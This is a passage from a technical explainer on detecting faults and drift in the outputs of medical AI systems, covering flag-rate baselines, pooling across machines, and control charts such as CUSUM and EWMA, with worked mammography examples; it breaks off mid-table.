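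Recording patients' age, sex and referral route helps to show whether a change in outputs comes from a fault or from a change in patients. In breast screening, the route includes whether the mammogram is the woman's first, which Smith and colleagues recorded along with her age and breast density. First screens have no earlier images for comparison, and in Kelly and colleagues' historical data the first human reader recalled 11.8% of them, compared with 5.5% of all screens.

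The time of each output can matter as much as the patient. In Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged the outputs of a model that predicts the progression of tetanus from a wearable sensor. At night, 39.8% of its alerts had a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14.6% by day. The study had only 15 patients, but a monitor that compared a night's outputs with a day's would probably have raised a false alarm.

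A log of hospital risk scores also needs to include the age of the data behind each score. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the scores from BEACON, which warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. In the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate blood test was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor could easily take that low score as reassuring. Earlier testing had suggested that the timing of blood tests had only a minor effect. The researchers found the larger effect because the log let them match each score to the time since the last test.

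### How pooling hides one faulty machine

Suppose a screening service has five machines that each take 200 mammograms a week, and the AI normally flags 10% of them. A fault on machine E then cuts the flag rate for its mammograms to 4%.

| Machine | Examinations | Flags | Flag rate | Normal weekly range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D (each) | 200 | 20 | 10% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| E | 200 | 8 | 4% | 5.8% to 14.2% |
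| All five together | 1,000 | 88 | 8.8% | 8.1% to 11.9% |

The normal range covers about 95% of weeks without a fault. Machine E's rate is clearly outside it, while the pooled rate is well inside. Pooling divides the change by five but reduces random variation only by the square root of five, so the pooled chart needs about five times as long to detect the fault. If a bad AI update affects all the machines equally, the pooled chart detects it about five times sooner than a chart for one machine, so both kinds are worth keeping.

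In Kelly and colleagues' historical data, the AI flagged 6.3% of 77,840 mammograms from an older Hologic model and 10.9% of 4,692 from a newer one. The combined rate was 6.6%, barely above the older model's rate.

Pooled figures can also change when no machine has changed. Blum and colleagues found that a single threshold flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines, 22.7% from GE machines and 5.0% from Philips machines, or 18.6% overall. If the programme retired the Philips machines and sent those women to the Siemens ones, the overall rate would rise to about 23%, assuming the women were otherwise similar. The pooled median score of 7 described none of the devices well, since their separate medians were 10, 8 and 3. The low rate on the Philips machines pointed to a real problem, because those machines accounted for 12 of the 16 cancers that radiologists had found at screening and the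 AI did not flag.

Separate charts for every combination of details would leave too few examinations in each chart. For example, five machines, three age groups, two referral routes and two AI versions make 60 groups, so 1,000 examinations a week would average about 17 per group. A hospital can store all the details, chart the output by machine and by site, and use the other details when it investigates an alarm.

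### Counts and rates

Suppose a sepsis model flags 50 of a hospital's 500 inpatients in a day. The hospital then cancels planned surgery, leaving 300 inpatients who are sicker on average, and the model flags 45 of them. The number of flagged patients has fallen by 10%, but the rate has risen from 10% to 15%. The rate is the better guide to the model's behaviour, although the count is the right measure of the nurses' workload from alerts. Interpreting the sepsis alert counts from 24 US hospitals in 2020 therefore also requires the number of inpatients.

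The rate depends on whether the hospital divides by scores or by patients. Noori and colleagues' log held about 1,060 records per patient in Bern, where the model ran repeatedly, and fewer than four per patient in New York, where another model predicted missed appointments. If a system produces a score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays above the threshold for six hours counts as 24 flagged scores but one flagged patient. Longer stays, or running the model more or less often, can therefore change the share of flagged scores even when the share of flagged patients stays the same.

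The flag rate also depends on whether the denominator includes failed runs. If a clinic sends 1,000 scans to an AI, 100 fail and the AI flags 90, the flag rate is 9% of scans sent and 10% of scans processed. The clinic should store all three counts, because the rate among processed scans could stay at 10% while failures increase.

### Where the baseline comes from

**Vendor validation data** are available from the first day and usually come with confirmed diagnoses, so the hospital knows how accurate the system was when it produced those outputs. But the vendor's patients and machines may differ from the hospital's. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) set thresholds for three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from one manufacturer's machines and applied them to images from another's. Thresholds set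 on Philips images cut false positives on GE images by 39% to 78%, depending on the AI, but also cut the number of cancers detected by 13% to 33%. Thresholds set on GE images raised false positives on Philips images by 63% to 442%. Thresholds set only on women aged 40 to 49 more than doubled false positives in the full population. A monitoring baseline with the same mismatch would raise alarms from the first week, or could conceal a fault that pushed the outputs towards the vendor's figures.

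**A local silent trial** runs the AI on current patients without showing clinicians its results. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends it for checking local accuracy and estimating how many alerts to expect. Kelly and colleagues' run shows that this is useful even when a site has its own historical data. They chose the first thresholds using images from around 2016. In live use about seven years later, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Newer machines probably explain part of the gap, and the readers had also become more selective. The team noticed the problem after about two weeks by checking the flag rate, long before cancer outcomes were available. After they raised the thresholds, the AI flagged 6.7% and 10%. The second service was still well above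 the team's target, which was a flag rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's recall rate.

In a silent trial, the human readers also provide an independent comparison. If their recall rate and the AI's flag rate rise together, the patients may have changed, whereas a rise in the AI's rate alone suggests a change in the AI or its images. But silent trials are usually short and may cover only one season. Going live can also change the outputs of a system that is working properly. In Bern, doctors were more likely to order a lactate test in the four hours after a BEACON alarm than at comparable times without one (74% against 60%). Noori and colleagues caution that the patient's decline could have caused both the alarm and the test. If alarms prompt tests, they give the model fresher data, and its later scores will differ from those in a silent trial.

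**The first weeks of use** avoid that problem and require no separate trial. Their main weakness is that a fault may already be present. Suppose an engineer installs a mammography machine with the wrong image processing, and the AI flags 20% of its images instead of 10%. The hospital takes 20% as normal and the chart stays flat. When somebody corrects the setting, the rate halves and the repair triggers the monitor's first alarm. Before accepting the baseline, the hospital should compare the early flag rate with the readers' recall rate, the vendor's figures and the rates on other machines of the same model, and ask experts to check a sample of cases.

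**A moving window** compares each period with a recent one, so the hospital doesn't have to reset the baseline whenever its patients change. Venugopal and colleagues compared each month's scores with the previous month's. For the first product, the divergence was 0.051 in both March and April 2020, 0.105 in May and 0.435 in June. The May batch held only 352 X-rays, and small samples raise this measure even when nothing has changed, so some of the May rise may be noise. The June batch held 994, so noise is unlikely to explain the much larger jump that month. A moving window can miss slow change, and a sudden shift soon becomes part of the baseline. If the outputs had stayed at their June level, comparing July with June would have shown nothing unusual.

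### A simulation of five baseline schemes

Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, compared several of these choices. Their model uses breast MRI to predict whether chemotherapy before surgery will remove all detectable cancer. They had 235 baseline predictions and 300 test predictions from four data sources, each of which they treated as a hospital site.

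They replaced stretches of the test predictions with artificial values, varying the strength and length of the drift and the size of the batches. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared each batch with the baseline and raised an alarm when the p-value was below 0.05. They ran all 27 combinations of settings 500 times under five schemes:

- Central pooling combines the outputs of all sites and compares them with the pooled baseline.
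- The pooled-baseline scheme tests each site separately against the baseline from all four sites.
- The site-baseline scheme tests each site against its own baseline.
- The first-batch scheme tests each site against its first batch of live outputs.
- The adaptive scheme starts with the pooled baseline and gradually mixes in the site's own outputs, but only when the test finds no drift.

The adaptive baseline is λ × P(pooled) + (1 − λ) × P(site), where λ starts at 1 and shrinks as data from the site accumulate.

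In the table, sensitivity and specificity are calculated over batches instead of patients. Sensitivity is the share of batches with drift that triggered an alarm, and specificity is the share of batches without drift that did not. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so a scheme scores well only if both are high.

| Scheme | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
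|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central pooling | 0.912 | 0.551 | 0.927 | 0.671 |
| Pooled baseline | 0.632 | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.723 |
| Site baseline | 0.746 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.774 |
| First batch | 0.756 | 0.657 | 0.799 | 0.685 |
| Adaptive | 0.713 | 0.818 | 0.793 | 0.743 |

Central pooling missed 45% of the drifted batches, as the five-machine example would suggest, although its alarms were the most reliable. Testing each site against the pooled baseline detected 90% of the drifted batches but raised false alarms in 35% of unchanged ones, presumably because the sites already differed from one another. Site baselines gave the best balance between detecting drift and avoiding false alarms, but they still raised false alarms in about 14% of unchanged batches, nearly three times the 5% that the test should allow. The first-batch scheme had by far the most variable results, with a standard deviation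 of 0.368 in its F1, as one would expect if its performance depends heavily on chance variation in a single batch.

The ranking is plausible, but the exact figures are not very reliable. Two sites had only 11 and 14 baseline predictions. With 11 in the baseline and 10 in a batch, the two cumulative distributions must differ by roughly 0.6 at some point before the test raises an alarm, so it would detect only a drastic change. The drift was also abrupt and artificial. The researchers did not simulate its causes, measure whether it would have reduced the model's accuracy, or test the schemes in a working hospital.

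### Batch size, storage and privacy

Larger batches reduce noise but delay the alarm. If a system normally flags 10% of cases, the share flagged will fall within about 6 percentage points of that rate in 95% of batches of 100 cases, within 3 points for batches of 400, and within 1.5 points for batches of 1,600. A clinic with 200 cases a week would need eight weeks to fill a batch of 1,600. A large batch can also mix cases from before and after a sudden shift, which may be why detection generally got worse as batches grew in Rafael-Palou and colleagues' simulation.

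Batches that are too small produce false alarms. In Bern, Noori and colleagues compared BEACON's accuracy for men and women in successive 18-day periods. The gap briefly crossed the warning limit and then shrank, which they attribute to small numbers of patients. The study had 212 admissions in 114 days, or about 33 per period. Batches with a fixed number of cases keep the noise constant, while batches that cover whole weeks all have the same mix of weekdays and weekends. A hospital that keeps individual records can try both.

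Storage is rarely a good reason to delete scores. At one kilobyte per record, the 2.9 million records from New York would take up about 3 gigabytes. Images and detailed traces of a model's intermediate steps are much larger. Noori and colleagues therefore suggest storing references to large inputs and keeping detailed traces for a shorter time than summaries. They also suggest recording full traces during pilots and after major updates, and only a sample at other times.

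A hospital needs well over a year of scores to compare one winter with the previous one. To check scores against later diagnoses, it must keep them until those diagnoses arrive, which took 39 months in Kelly and colleagues' historical study of UK breast screening. It should keep the original baseline for as long as the system is in use, along with a note of who accepted it and why.

A log of this kind is sensitive health data, and it can also reveal how individual clinicians respond to alerts. Noori and colleagues call for access limited by role, a record of who has viewed the log, and the same legal safeguards as for other health records. At the UK teaching hospital described in *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*, a script removes identifying details from images before researchers can extract the images, and only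 trained staff with approval get access. For output monitoring, replacing names with codes is usually better than removing identity entirely, because the hospital needs a protected way to trace each record to the patient, both to check that the result belongs to the right person and to add a diagnosis that arrives years later. Most people who look at the charts need only weekly totals, but even totals can identify someone if a group contains only one or two patients.

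## Detecting a sudden shift

Flag rates rise and fall every week even when nothing is wrong, because each week brings different patients. Quality engineers call this common-cause variation. A change with a specific cause, such as new scanner software or a broken data feed, is special-cause variation. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) describes how hospitals can separate the two with a control chart, which plots a monitored quantity over time and raises an alarm when that quantity crosses a limit.

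Two figures describe how well a chart works. The detection delay is the time or number of cases between the start of a change and the alarm. The false-alarm interval is the average time or number of cases between alarms when nothing has changed. Tighter limits shorten both, so a hospital choosing a chart has to decide how many false alarms it will accept in return for faster detection.

### The simple chart

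The simplest chart plots one flag rate per batch of cases, with limits three standard deviations either side of the baseline. If p₀ is the baseline flag rate and n is the number of cases in each batch,

limits = p₀ ± 3 √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

The screening clinic from the earlier examples reads 500 mammograms a week and normally flags 10.8% of them. One standard deviation is 1.4 percentage points, so the limits are 6.6% and 15.0%. When nothing has changed, about 0.27% of weekly points fall outside them. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, converts this into an average of one false alarm every 370 points, or about seven years for this clinic. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first year is still 13%.

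If specificity falls from 90% to 80%, the flag rate rises to 20.7% and the chart will almost certainly raise an alarm after the first full week. If specificity falls only to 88%, the flag rate rises to 12.8%, and each weekly point has about an 8% chance of crossing the upper limit. The alarm then takes about 12 weeks on average, during which the system wrongly flags about 10 extra women a week. Several weeks in a row at around 12.8% would look suspicious to anyone studying the chart, but the alarm rule is applied to each week separately.

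If batches are too small, the chart also cannot detect a drop in the flagging rate. With 50 mammograms a week, the formula puts the lower limit below zero, so the chart could not raise an alarm even if the AI stopped flagging anyone. At a normal flagging rate of 10.8%, a batch needs at least 75 cases for a lower limit above zero. For an X-ray finding that the AI flags in 1% of images, a batch needs about 900.

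### How CUSUM works

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart uses data from earlier batches as well as the current one. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, begins with a plain running total of each batch's deviation from the expected mean. In its example, the total stays near zero for seven batches and climbs steadily from the eighth, when the mean increases. The plain total has no alarm limit, though, and can move far from zero by chance.

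The standard version solves this with two running sums, one for increases and one for decreases. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, write them as

S_hi(i) = max(0, S_hi(i − 1) + xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

S_lo(i) = max(0, S_lo(i − 1) + μ₀ − K − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the flag rate (or any other monitored quantity) in period i, and μ₀ is its baseline mean. Both sums start at zero. K is the allowance, the part of each deviation left out of the sums. The upper sum grows when the flag rate is more than K above the baseline and otherwise shrinks. Because neither sum can go below zero, a long run of low flag rates can't delay an alarm about a later rise. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit H.

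Hospitals usually set K and H in standard deviations of the monitored quantity, so that K = kσ and H = hσ. They usually choose k to be half the shift they most want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

For the clinic, σ is 1.4 percentage points, so with k = 0.5 and h = 5, K is 0.7 points and H is 7.0 points. The upper sum grows in weeks when the flag rate is above 11.5%, and the lower sum grows when it is below 10.1%. Suppose specificity falls to 88% at the start of week 3.

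| Week | Flag rate | Upper sum | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 12.6% | 1.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12.2% | 3.7 | 0 |
| 6 | 13.6% | 5.8 | 0 |
| 7 | 12.8% | 7.1 | 0 |

The upper sum passed 7.0 in week 7, although no single week came close to the simple chart's limit of 15.0%. The upper sum was last at zero in week 2, which gives a rough date for the change.

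On average, this CUSUM takes about 6 weeks to detect the fall in specificity, half as long as the simple chart takes. It also raises fewer false alarms, about one every 465 weeks instead of one every 370. It has little advantage for big jumps, because both charts would detect a rise to 20.7% in the first week.

### Detection delay against false alarms

Prathapan and colleagues, a team led by FDA researchers, measured this trade-off on real mammograms. They ran examinations from 12,800 women without cancer through an AI model that had won a breast cancer detection competition. Each simulated run had 60 normal days with 100 examinations a day, followed by 60 days in which a filter removed noise from the images before the AI read them. A clinic could cause a similar change by altering its image processing.

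The filter improved the model's specificity from 83.7% to 87.6%, but a chart should detect changes in either direction. The shift was about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the daily figures. The researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each setting.

| k | h | Average detection delay | False-alarm interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
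| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | no false alarms |

The false-alarm interval grows much faster than the delay. With k = 0.5, raising h from 4 to 5 adds one day to the delay and more than triples the interval. With h = 4, doubling k adds four days to the delay and makes the interval about 50 times as long.

The longest average interval between false alarms, 14,979 days, implies only about four false alarms, because the 1,000 runs contained 60,000 normal days in total. The shortest, 285 days at k = 0.5 and h = 4, may be too optimistic. A standard approximation for independent, normally distributed days gives about 170. The simulated interval may be longer because each run used 12,000 of the 12,800 available examinations, which would keep the run's average unusually close to the baseline.

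A large k is a poor choice when the shift is small. In another simulation, Prathapan and colleagues lowered the mean of an artificial performance measure by 0.6 standard deviations. With h = 4, the average delay was 26.5 days at k = 0.6 and 184 days at k = 1. At k = 1, the allowance is larger than the shift, so the sum tends to shrink even after the change, and an alarm depends on a chance run of days with unusually low performance.

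Measuring specificity requires knowing which women did not have cancer. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, avoided this requirement by applying CUSUM to the share of negative results, which is 1 minus the flag rate. CUSUM detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations after about 5 days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. They also found that a chart tuned to small shifts can work well when the daily figures are not normally distributed.

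This is useful evidence that CUSUM can work without a reference standard. But like any chart of the flag rate in screening, it could fail to detect that an AI had stopped finding half the cancers.

The size of a 1.5-standard-deviation shift also depends on how many cases a clinic handles each day. At a flag rate of 10.8%, a clinic with 40 cases a day has a daily standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, so a 1.5-standard-deviation shift would raise the rate to about 18%. At a clinic with 160 cases a day, the same shift would raise it to only about 14.5%. The smaller clinic would need much longer than five days to detect a rise to 14.5%.

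Hospitals can calculate the settings, k and h, with *AIM-CU*, a free tool from DIDSR, an FDA research division. The tool derives them from an acceptable false-alarm rate, then estimates the detection delay for a given shift. The FDA states that using the software does not imply FDA endorsement or bring any advantage in regulatory decisions.

### Updating the chart after every case

The charts so far wait for a day or week to end before adding a point. A hospital can instead update a CUSUM after each patient. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the formula for surgical outcomes such as death, and the same arithmetic works for AI flags. If θ₀ is the baseline flag rate and θ₁ is the higher rate that the hospital wants to detect, each case gets a weight:

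W = ln(θ₁/θ₀) if the AI flags the case

W = ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)) if it does not

The running sum is then Xᵢ = max(0, Xᵢ₋₁ + Wᵢ), with an alarm when X reaches h.

Each weight is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be at the new rate and at the old one. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, a flagged case adds 0.69 because it is twice as probable at the new rate. An unflagged case subtracts 0.12, so about six of them cancel one flag. A sum of 7 means that the results since the sum was last at zero are about 1,100 times as probable at the new rate as at the old one. (Here h is a total of these weights, so its values aren't comparable with those in the FDA-led studies.)

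### Adjusting for each patient's risk

A surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more deaths than an equally skilled colleague who doesn't. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) adjusted for this in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* by estimating each patient's risk, so that the death of a low-risk patient counts more heavily against the surgeon than the death of a high-risk one.

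For AI outputs, the expected risk becomes an expected flag probability. The hospital takes its baseline cases and fits a statistical model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts how likely the AI is to flag a patient of a given age, sex and referral route. If pᵢ is that probability for patient i, and the chart is looking for an R-fold change in the odds of a flag, the weights are

W = ln(R/(1 − pᵢ + R pᵢ)) if the AI flags the case

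W = ln(1/(1 − pᵢ + R pᵢ)) if it does not

The table shows the weights for a doubling of the odds (R = 2).

| Expected flag probability | Weight if flagged | Weight if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.64 | −0.05 |
| 30% | +0.43 | −0.26 |

A flag is stronger evidence of a change when the AI rarely flags that kind of patient. Because patients differ, no simple formula gives the right limit h, so hospitals have to find it by simulation, as Luis and colleagues did for chest X-ray findings.

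Adjustment helps with harmless changes in case mix, such as the new clinic for women with symptoms in the earlier example. Adjusting the chart for referral route would account for the clinic's extra flags. But this requires baseline outputs for women with symptoms, and a programme that has never examined them will have none when the clinic opens.

Hospitals should be careful about what they adjust for. Suppose a hospital adjusts for breast density, which software measures from the same mammograms that the AI reads. If a scanner upgrade makes all breasts look denser, the statistical model will predict more flags, and the chart may not signal a change even as false positives rise. Adjusting for facts that the scanner cannot alter, such as age, is safer.

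### The Aberdeen software upgrade

The best-documented sudden shift in medical AI comes from a breast screening service in Aberdeen, Scotland. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues ran the AI system Mia on stored mammograms from 55,916 routine screens done between April 2016 and March 2019. The service used five Hologic machines of the same model, and the researchers knew of no differences between them at the start.

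Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1. At the vendor's original threshold of 0.1117, it flagged 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The vendor then used 16,204 screens from the researchers to calculate a threshold of 0.2938 for the site. Some of these screens came from outside the three-year period, because the researchers had collected data from February 2016 to March 2020.

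At this new threshold, the monthly flag rate rose abruptly on four of the machines, at different dates. The information stored with the images showed that each rise coincided with that machine's software upgrade from version 1.7 to 1.8. The estimated upgrade dates were September 2016 for one machine and February, March and May 2019 for the other three. The fifth machine was a mobile unit that the service did not upgrade during the study.

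| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag rate, by month | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader's recall rate, by month | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Strong evidence suggests that the upgrades caused the jumps. The AI version did not change. The first human reader's results hardly changed, which makes a sudden change in the women screened unlikely. Screening found cancer in only 0.8% of women, so a real increase in cancer could not plausibly explain the extra flags. Because the upgrades happened months or years apart, a single outside event could not have caused all four jumps.

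The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it. On the 45,444 screens that the vendor had not used for calibration, the AI then flagged 13.0% of women, including 277 (91.4%) of the 303 whose cancers were found at screening. The first human reader recalled 5.4% of women, including 261 (86.1%) of those 303. Setting the later threshold required 6,341 screens, and the upgraded machines had imaged so few cancers that the researchers had to supply 35 extra cases.

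The AI read only stored images, so no woman was recalled because of it and no clinician was using it when the upgrades took place. The Royal College of Radiologists describes the case as live use, with a clinical team noticing after a routine upgrade that the AI's recall rate had tripled to nearly 50%. That figure appears to be the 47.7% recall rate at the vendor's original threshold, which was calculated from screens both before and after the upgrades. At the site's own threshold, the highest monthly rate after an upgrade was 38.6%.

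### Working a chart on the Aberdeen figures

Since nobody was monitoring the AI at the time, the detection delay has to be calculated. A baseline of 11% is near the middle of the monthly rates before the upgrade, and 30% is near the middle of those after it. The weights for a case-by-case CUSUM are then

flagged: ln(0.30/0.11) = +1.00

not flagged: ln(0.70/0.89) = −0.24

At a flag rate of 11%, the average weight is 0.11 × 1.00 − 0.89 × 0.24 = −0.10, so the sum keeps returning to zero. At 30%, the average is 0.30 × 1.00 − 0.70 × 0.24 = +0.13, and the sum climbs.

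With h = 7, a common shortcut gives a delay of about 45 screens and a false alarm about every 10,500 screens. The shortcut leaves out how far the last flagged case usually carries the sum past the limit. Including this overshoot raises the estimated delay to about 49 screens and the estimated false-alarm interval to about 17,000.

Assuming 250 working days a year, the four upgraded machines each handled about 18 screens per working day, so the chart would have raised an alarm on about the third working day after an upgrade. In the slowest month after an upgrade, with 164 screens, the alarm would have taken just over six working days.

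| Limit h | Screens before the alarm | Working days | False-alarm interval, one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34 | 2 | 2,300 screens (6 months) |
| 7 | 49 | 3 | 17,000 screens (nearly 4 years) |
| 9 | 64 | 3 to 4 | 127,000 screens (28 years) |

Raising the limit by 2 adds only about 15 screens to the delay but cuts false alarms to roughly a seventh. For a shift this large, there is little reason to choose a low limit. A service with four charts should expect four times as many false alarms as one with a single chart, so h = 7 would give Aberdeen about one a year.

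A simple monthly chart would also have detected the shift, but more slowly. Even in the month with the lowest rate after the upgrade, the AI flagged 79 of 332 screens (23.8%). That is above the upper limit of 16.2% for that many screens, so the chart would have raised an alarm at the end of the month.

The delay depends heavily on how far the flag rate moves. These figures are for the same chart, with h = 7.

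| Flag rate after the change | Screens before the alarm | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| 38.6% | 29 | 2 |
| 30% | 49 | 3 |
| 23.8% | 95 | 5 |
| 15% | 1,200 | 66 |

Below a flag rate of about 19%, the average weight is negative and the sum tends to fall back to zero, which is why a rise to 15% takes so long to detect. A single chart for the whole service would also have been much slower, because only one machine had the new software in September 2016. If that machine handled a fifth of the screens, the overall rate would have risen only to about 15%, and the alarm would have taken about 16 working days instead of three.

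Choosing 30% as the target uses hindsight, but a chart tuned to a rise from 11% to 20% would still have detected the actual jump to 30% after about 66 screens, or four working days.

Decreases take longer to detect because unflagged cases are common and each one is weak evidence. For a fall from 11% to 5%, an unflagged case adds only 0.07 to the sum. With h = 7, detection would take about 280 screens, or 15 working days.

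### Uncertain baselines and extra variation

These calculations assume that the hospital knows the normal flag rate exactly and that it never changes. Neither is likely to be true.

If a hospital measures an 11% baseline from 1,000 screens, the true rate could easily be from 9% to 13%. If it is 13%, the chart with h = 7 would raise a false alarm about every 3,900 screens (roughly every 10 months on each machine) instead of every 17,000. A baseline of 10,000 screens would narrow the uncertainty to about 0.6 percentage points either way, but one Aberdeen machine would need more than two years to collect that many. Machines of the same model, with the same software and similar flag rates, could share a baseline and reach 10,000 in about six months.

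The normal rate can also vary from month to month by more than chance would produce. Before the Aberdeen upgrade, the highest monthly rate (183 flags in 1,382 screens) was 2.7 standard deviations above 11% and the lowest (63 in 760) was 2.4 below, a spread only slightly wider than chance would give over three years of monthly figures. Kelly and colleagues saw substantial variation from week to week in their live London data, and warned that it makes drift hard to detect when few of the women screened have cancer.

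Suppose the true rate is 9% in half of all months and 13% in the other half. The average is still 11%, but the false-alarm interval falls from 17,000 screens to about 7,500, because the months at 13% cause far more extra alarms than the months at 9% prevent. Raising h from 7 to about 8 restores the original interval and adds only about 8 screens to the delay. A hospital looking for a large jump can therefore avoid the extra false alarms from ordinary variation with little added delay. This would not work as well for a small shift, because ordinary variation can look like one.

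A later example of a small shift comes from Aberdeen. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran Mia on 10,889 women's current mammograms in 2023. They paused all hardware and software changes to the mammography machines during the study because of the earlier findings. The vendor recommended recalibrating the AI first, but they did not have time, so they reused thresholds from the older data.

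The AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study. De Vries, Lip and colleagues suggest natural variation or a change in the machines' software before the study began as possible explanations. The difference is more than four times its standard error, so chance differences in which women attended are unlikely to explain it alone. The AI had also moved from version 2.0.1 to version 3, which could have changed its scores. A chart with a 13% baseline, tuned to detect a jump to 30%, would need about 6,000 screens on average to detect a rise this small.

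The same study had a much larger fault that would not have appeared in the flag rate. An old coding error logged staff out after 30 minutes of inactivity, and images from 4,992 women (29.1%) never reached the AI. Human readers recalled 4.2% of these women and 4.4% of the others, so the missing cases were probably not unusual. A case-by-case CUSUM can track missing outputs in the same way as flags. If the service had expected 2% of examinations to have no AI result, a chart tuned to detect a rise to 29% would have raised an alarm after about 15 examinations.

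## Detecting gradual drift

Gradual drift can change the flag rate substantially without any single monthly change standing out. Suppose an AI flags 10% of the 1,000 scans it reads each month, and the rate then rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. Random variation in the monthly rate has a standard deviation of 0.95 points, nearly five times the monthly rise. After 15 months the AI flags 13% of scans, and the clinic has 30 extra patients a month to follow up.

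### Moving and fixed baselines

Comparing each month with the one before is almost useless for detecting drift this slow. The difference between two months has a standard error of 1.34 points, so a rise of 0.2 points is 0.15 standard errors. A test at the 5% level would raise an alarm in about 5.3% of months, compared with 5% when nothing is changing. Even if the rate climbed to 30% at this pace, the chance of an alarm in any given month would not increase.

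A longer moving baseline helps only a little. The average of the previous 12 months is 1.3 points below the current month's flag rate, or about 1.3 standard errors. That gap never widens, because the baseline rises as fast as the flag rate.

The gap between the rate and a fixed baseline of 10% grows every month. A chart with limits at three standard deviations has an upper limit of 12.85%, which the rate passes in month 15. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 4 has an allowance of 0.47 points and a limit of 3.79. Its upper sum stays at zero for the first two months, reaches 3.75 in month 8 and passes the limit in month 9.

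An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is another way to use earlier months:

Zₜ = λxₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁

Here xₜ is the flag rate in month t, and Z starts at the baseline. With λ = 0.2, the current month counts for 20% of the average, the previous month for 16% and the one before that for 12.8%. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the limits can be tighter. They settle at μ₀ ± 3σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), which here is 0.95 percentage points either side of 10%.

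| Comparison | First alarm | Flag rate by then | Extra flags so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month with the previous month | None expected | – | – |
| Three-standard-deviation chart, fixed baseline | Month 15 | 13.0% | 240 |
| EWMA, fixed baseline | Month 9 | 11.8% | 90 |
| CUSUM, fixed baseline | Month 9 | 11.8% | 90 |

These dates assume that the hospital knows the 10% baseline exactly, that the drift is linear and starts in month 1, and that case numbers and seasons have no effect. They also don't account for noise. Observed rates scatter around the line, and each month is another chance to cross the limit, so the alarm comes earlier on average, around month 10 or 11 for the simple chart and month 8 for the CUSUM.

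With h = 4, the CUSUM also raises more false alarms than the simple chart. Setting h to 5 removes this disadvantage, and the noise-free alarm still comes in month 9. At a hospital with 4,000 scans a month, the simple chart would raise its alarm in month 8 and the CUSUM in month 6.

Moving and fixed baselines behave differently over time, as the arrival of COVID-19 shows. Kore and colleagues used a moving baseline, comparing 500 X-rays from one 30-day period with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between them. Their test signalled drift after the first wave began and again after it ended. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024) compared X-rays from Massachusetts General Hospital with a fixed baseline, October to December 2019. Its drift measure rose in mid-March 2020 and was still high in June 2021.

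Baselines that adapt cautiously can still absorb a slow drift, as other moving baselines can. The adaptive scheme that Rafael-Palou and colleagues tested can keep a sudden shift out of its baseline, but a slow drift can go undetected in every drift test.

A fixed baseline eventually goes out of date, for example after a permanent change in the patients a hospital sees. Merkow and colleagues demonstrated a reset on 1 January 2021, using the last three months of 2020 as the new reference, and their measure returned to its normal range. They recommend resetting only after an audit and any necessary repairs. In their data, the model's AUC for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) fell in spring 2020 and stayed low, so a reset without an audit would have silenced the alarm while the model was still performing worse.

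### Comparing whole score distributions

A drift may reach the scores before it reaches the flag rate, so hospitals often compare whole distributions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is

D = max |F₀(s) − Fₜ(s)|

where F₀(s) and Fₜ(s) are the shares of baseline and current scores at or below s. With n baseline scores and m current ones, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 √(1/n + 1/m).

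The population stability index (PSI) first divides the scores into bands. If qⱼ is the baseline share in band j and Pⱼ is the current share,

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(Pⱼ/qⱼ)

The table applies it to invented scores that fit the slow-drift example, with a flagging threshold of 0.8.

| Score band | Baseline | Month 15 | Contribution to PSI |
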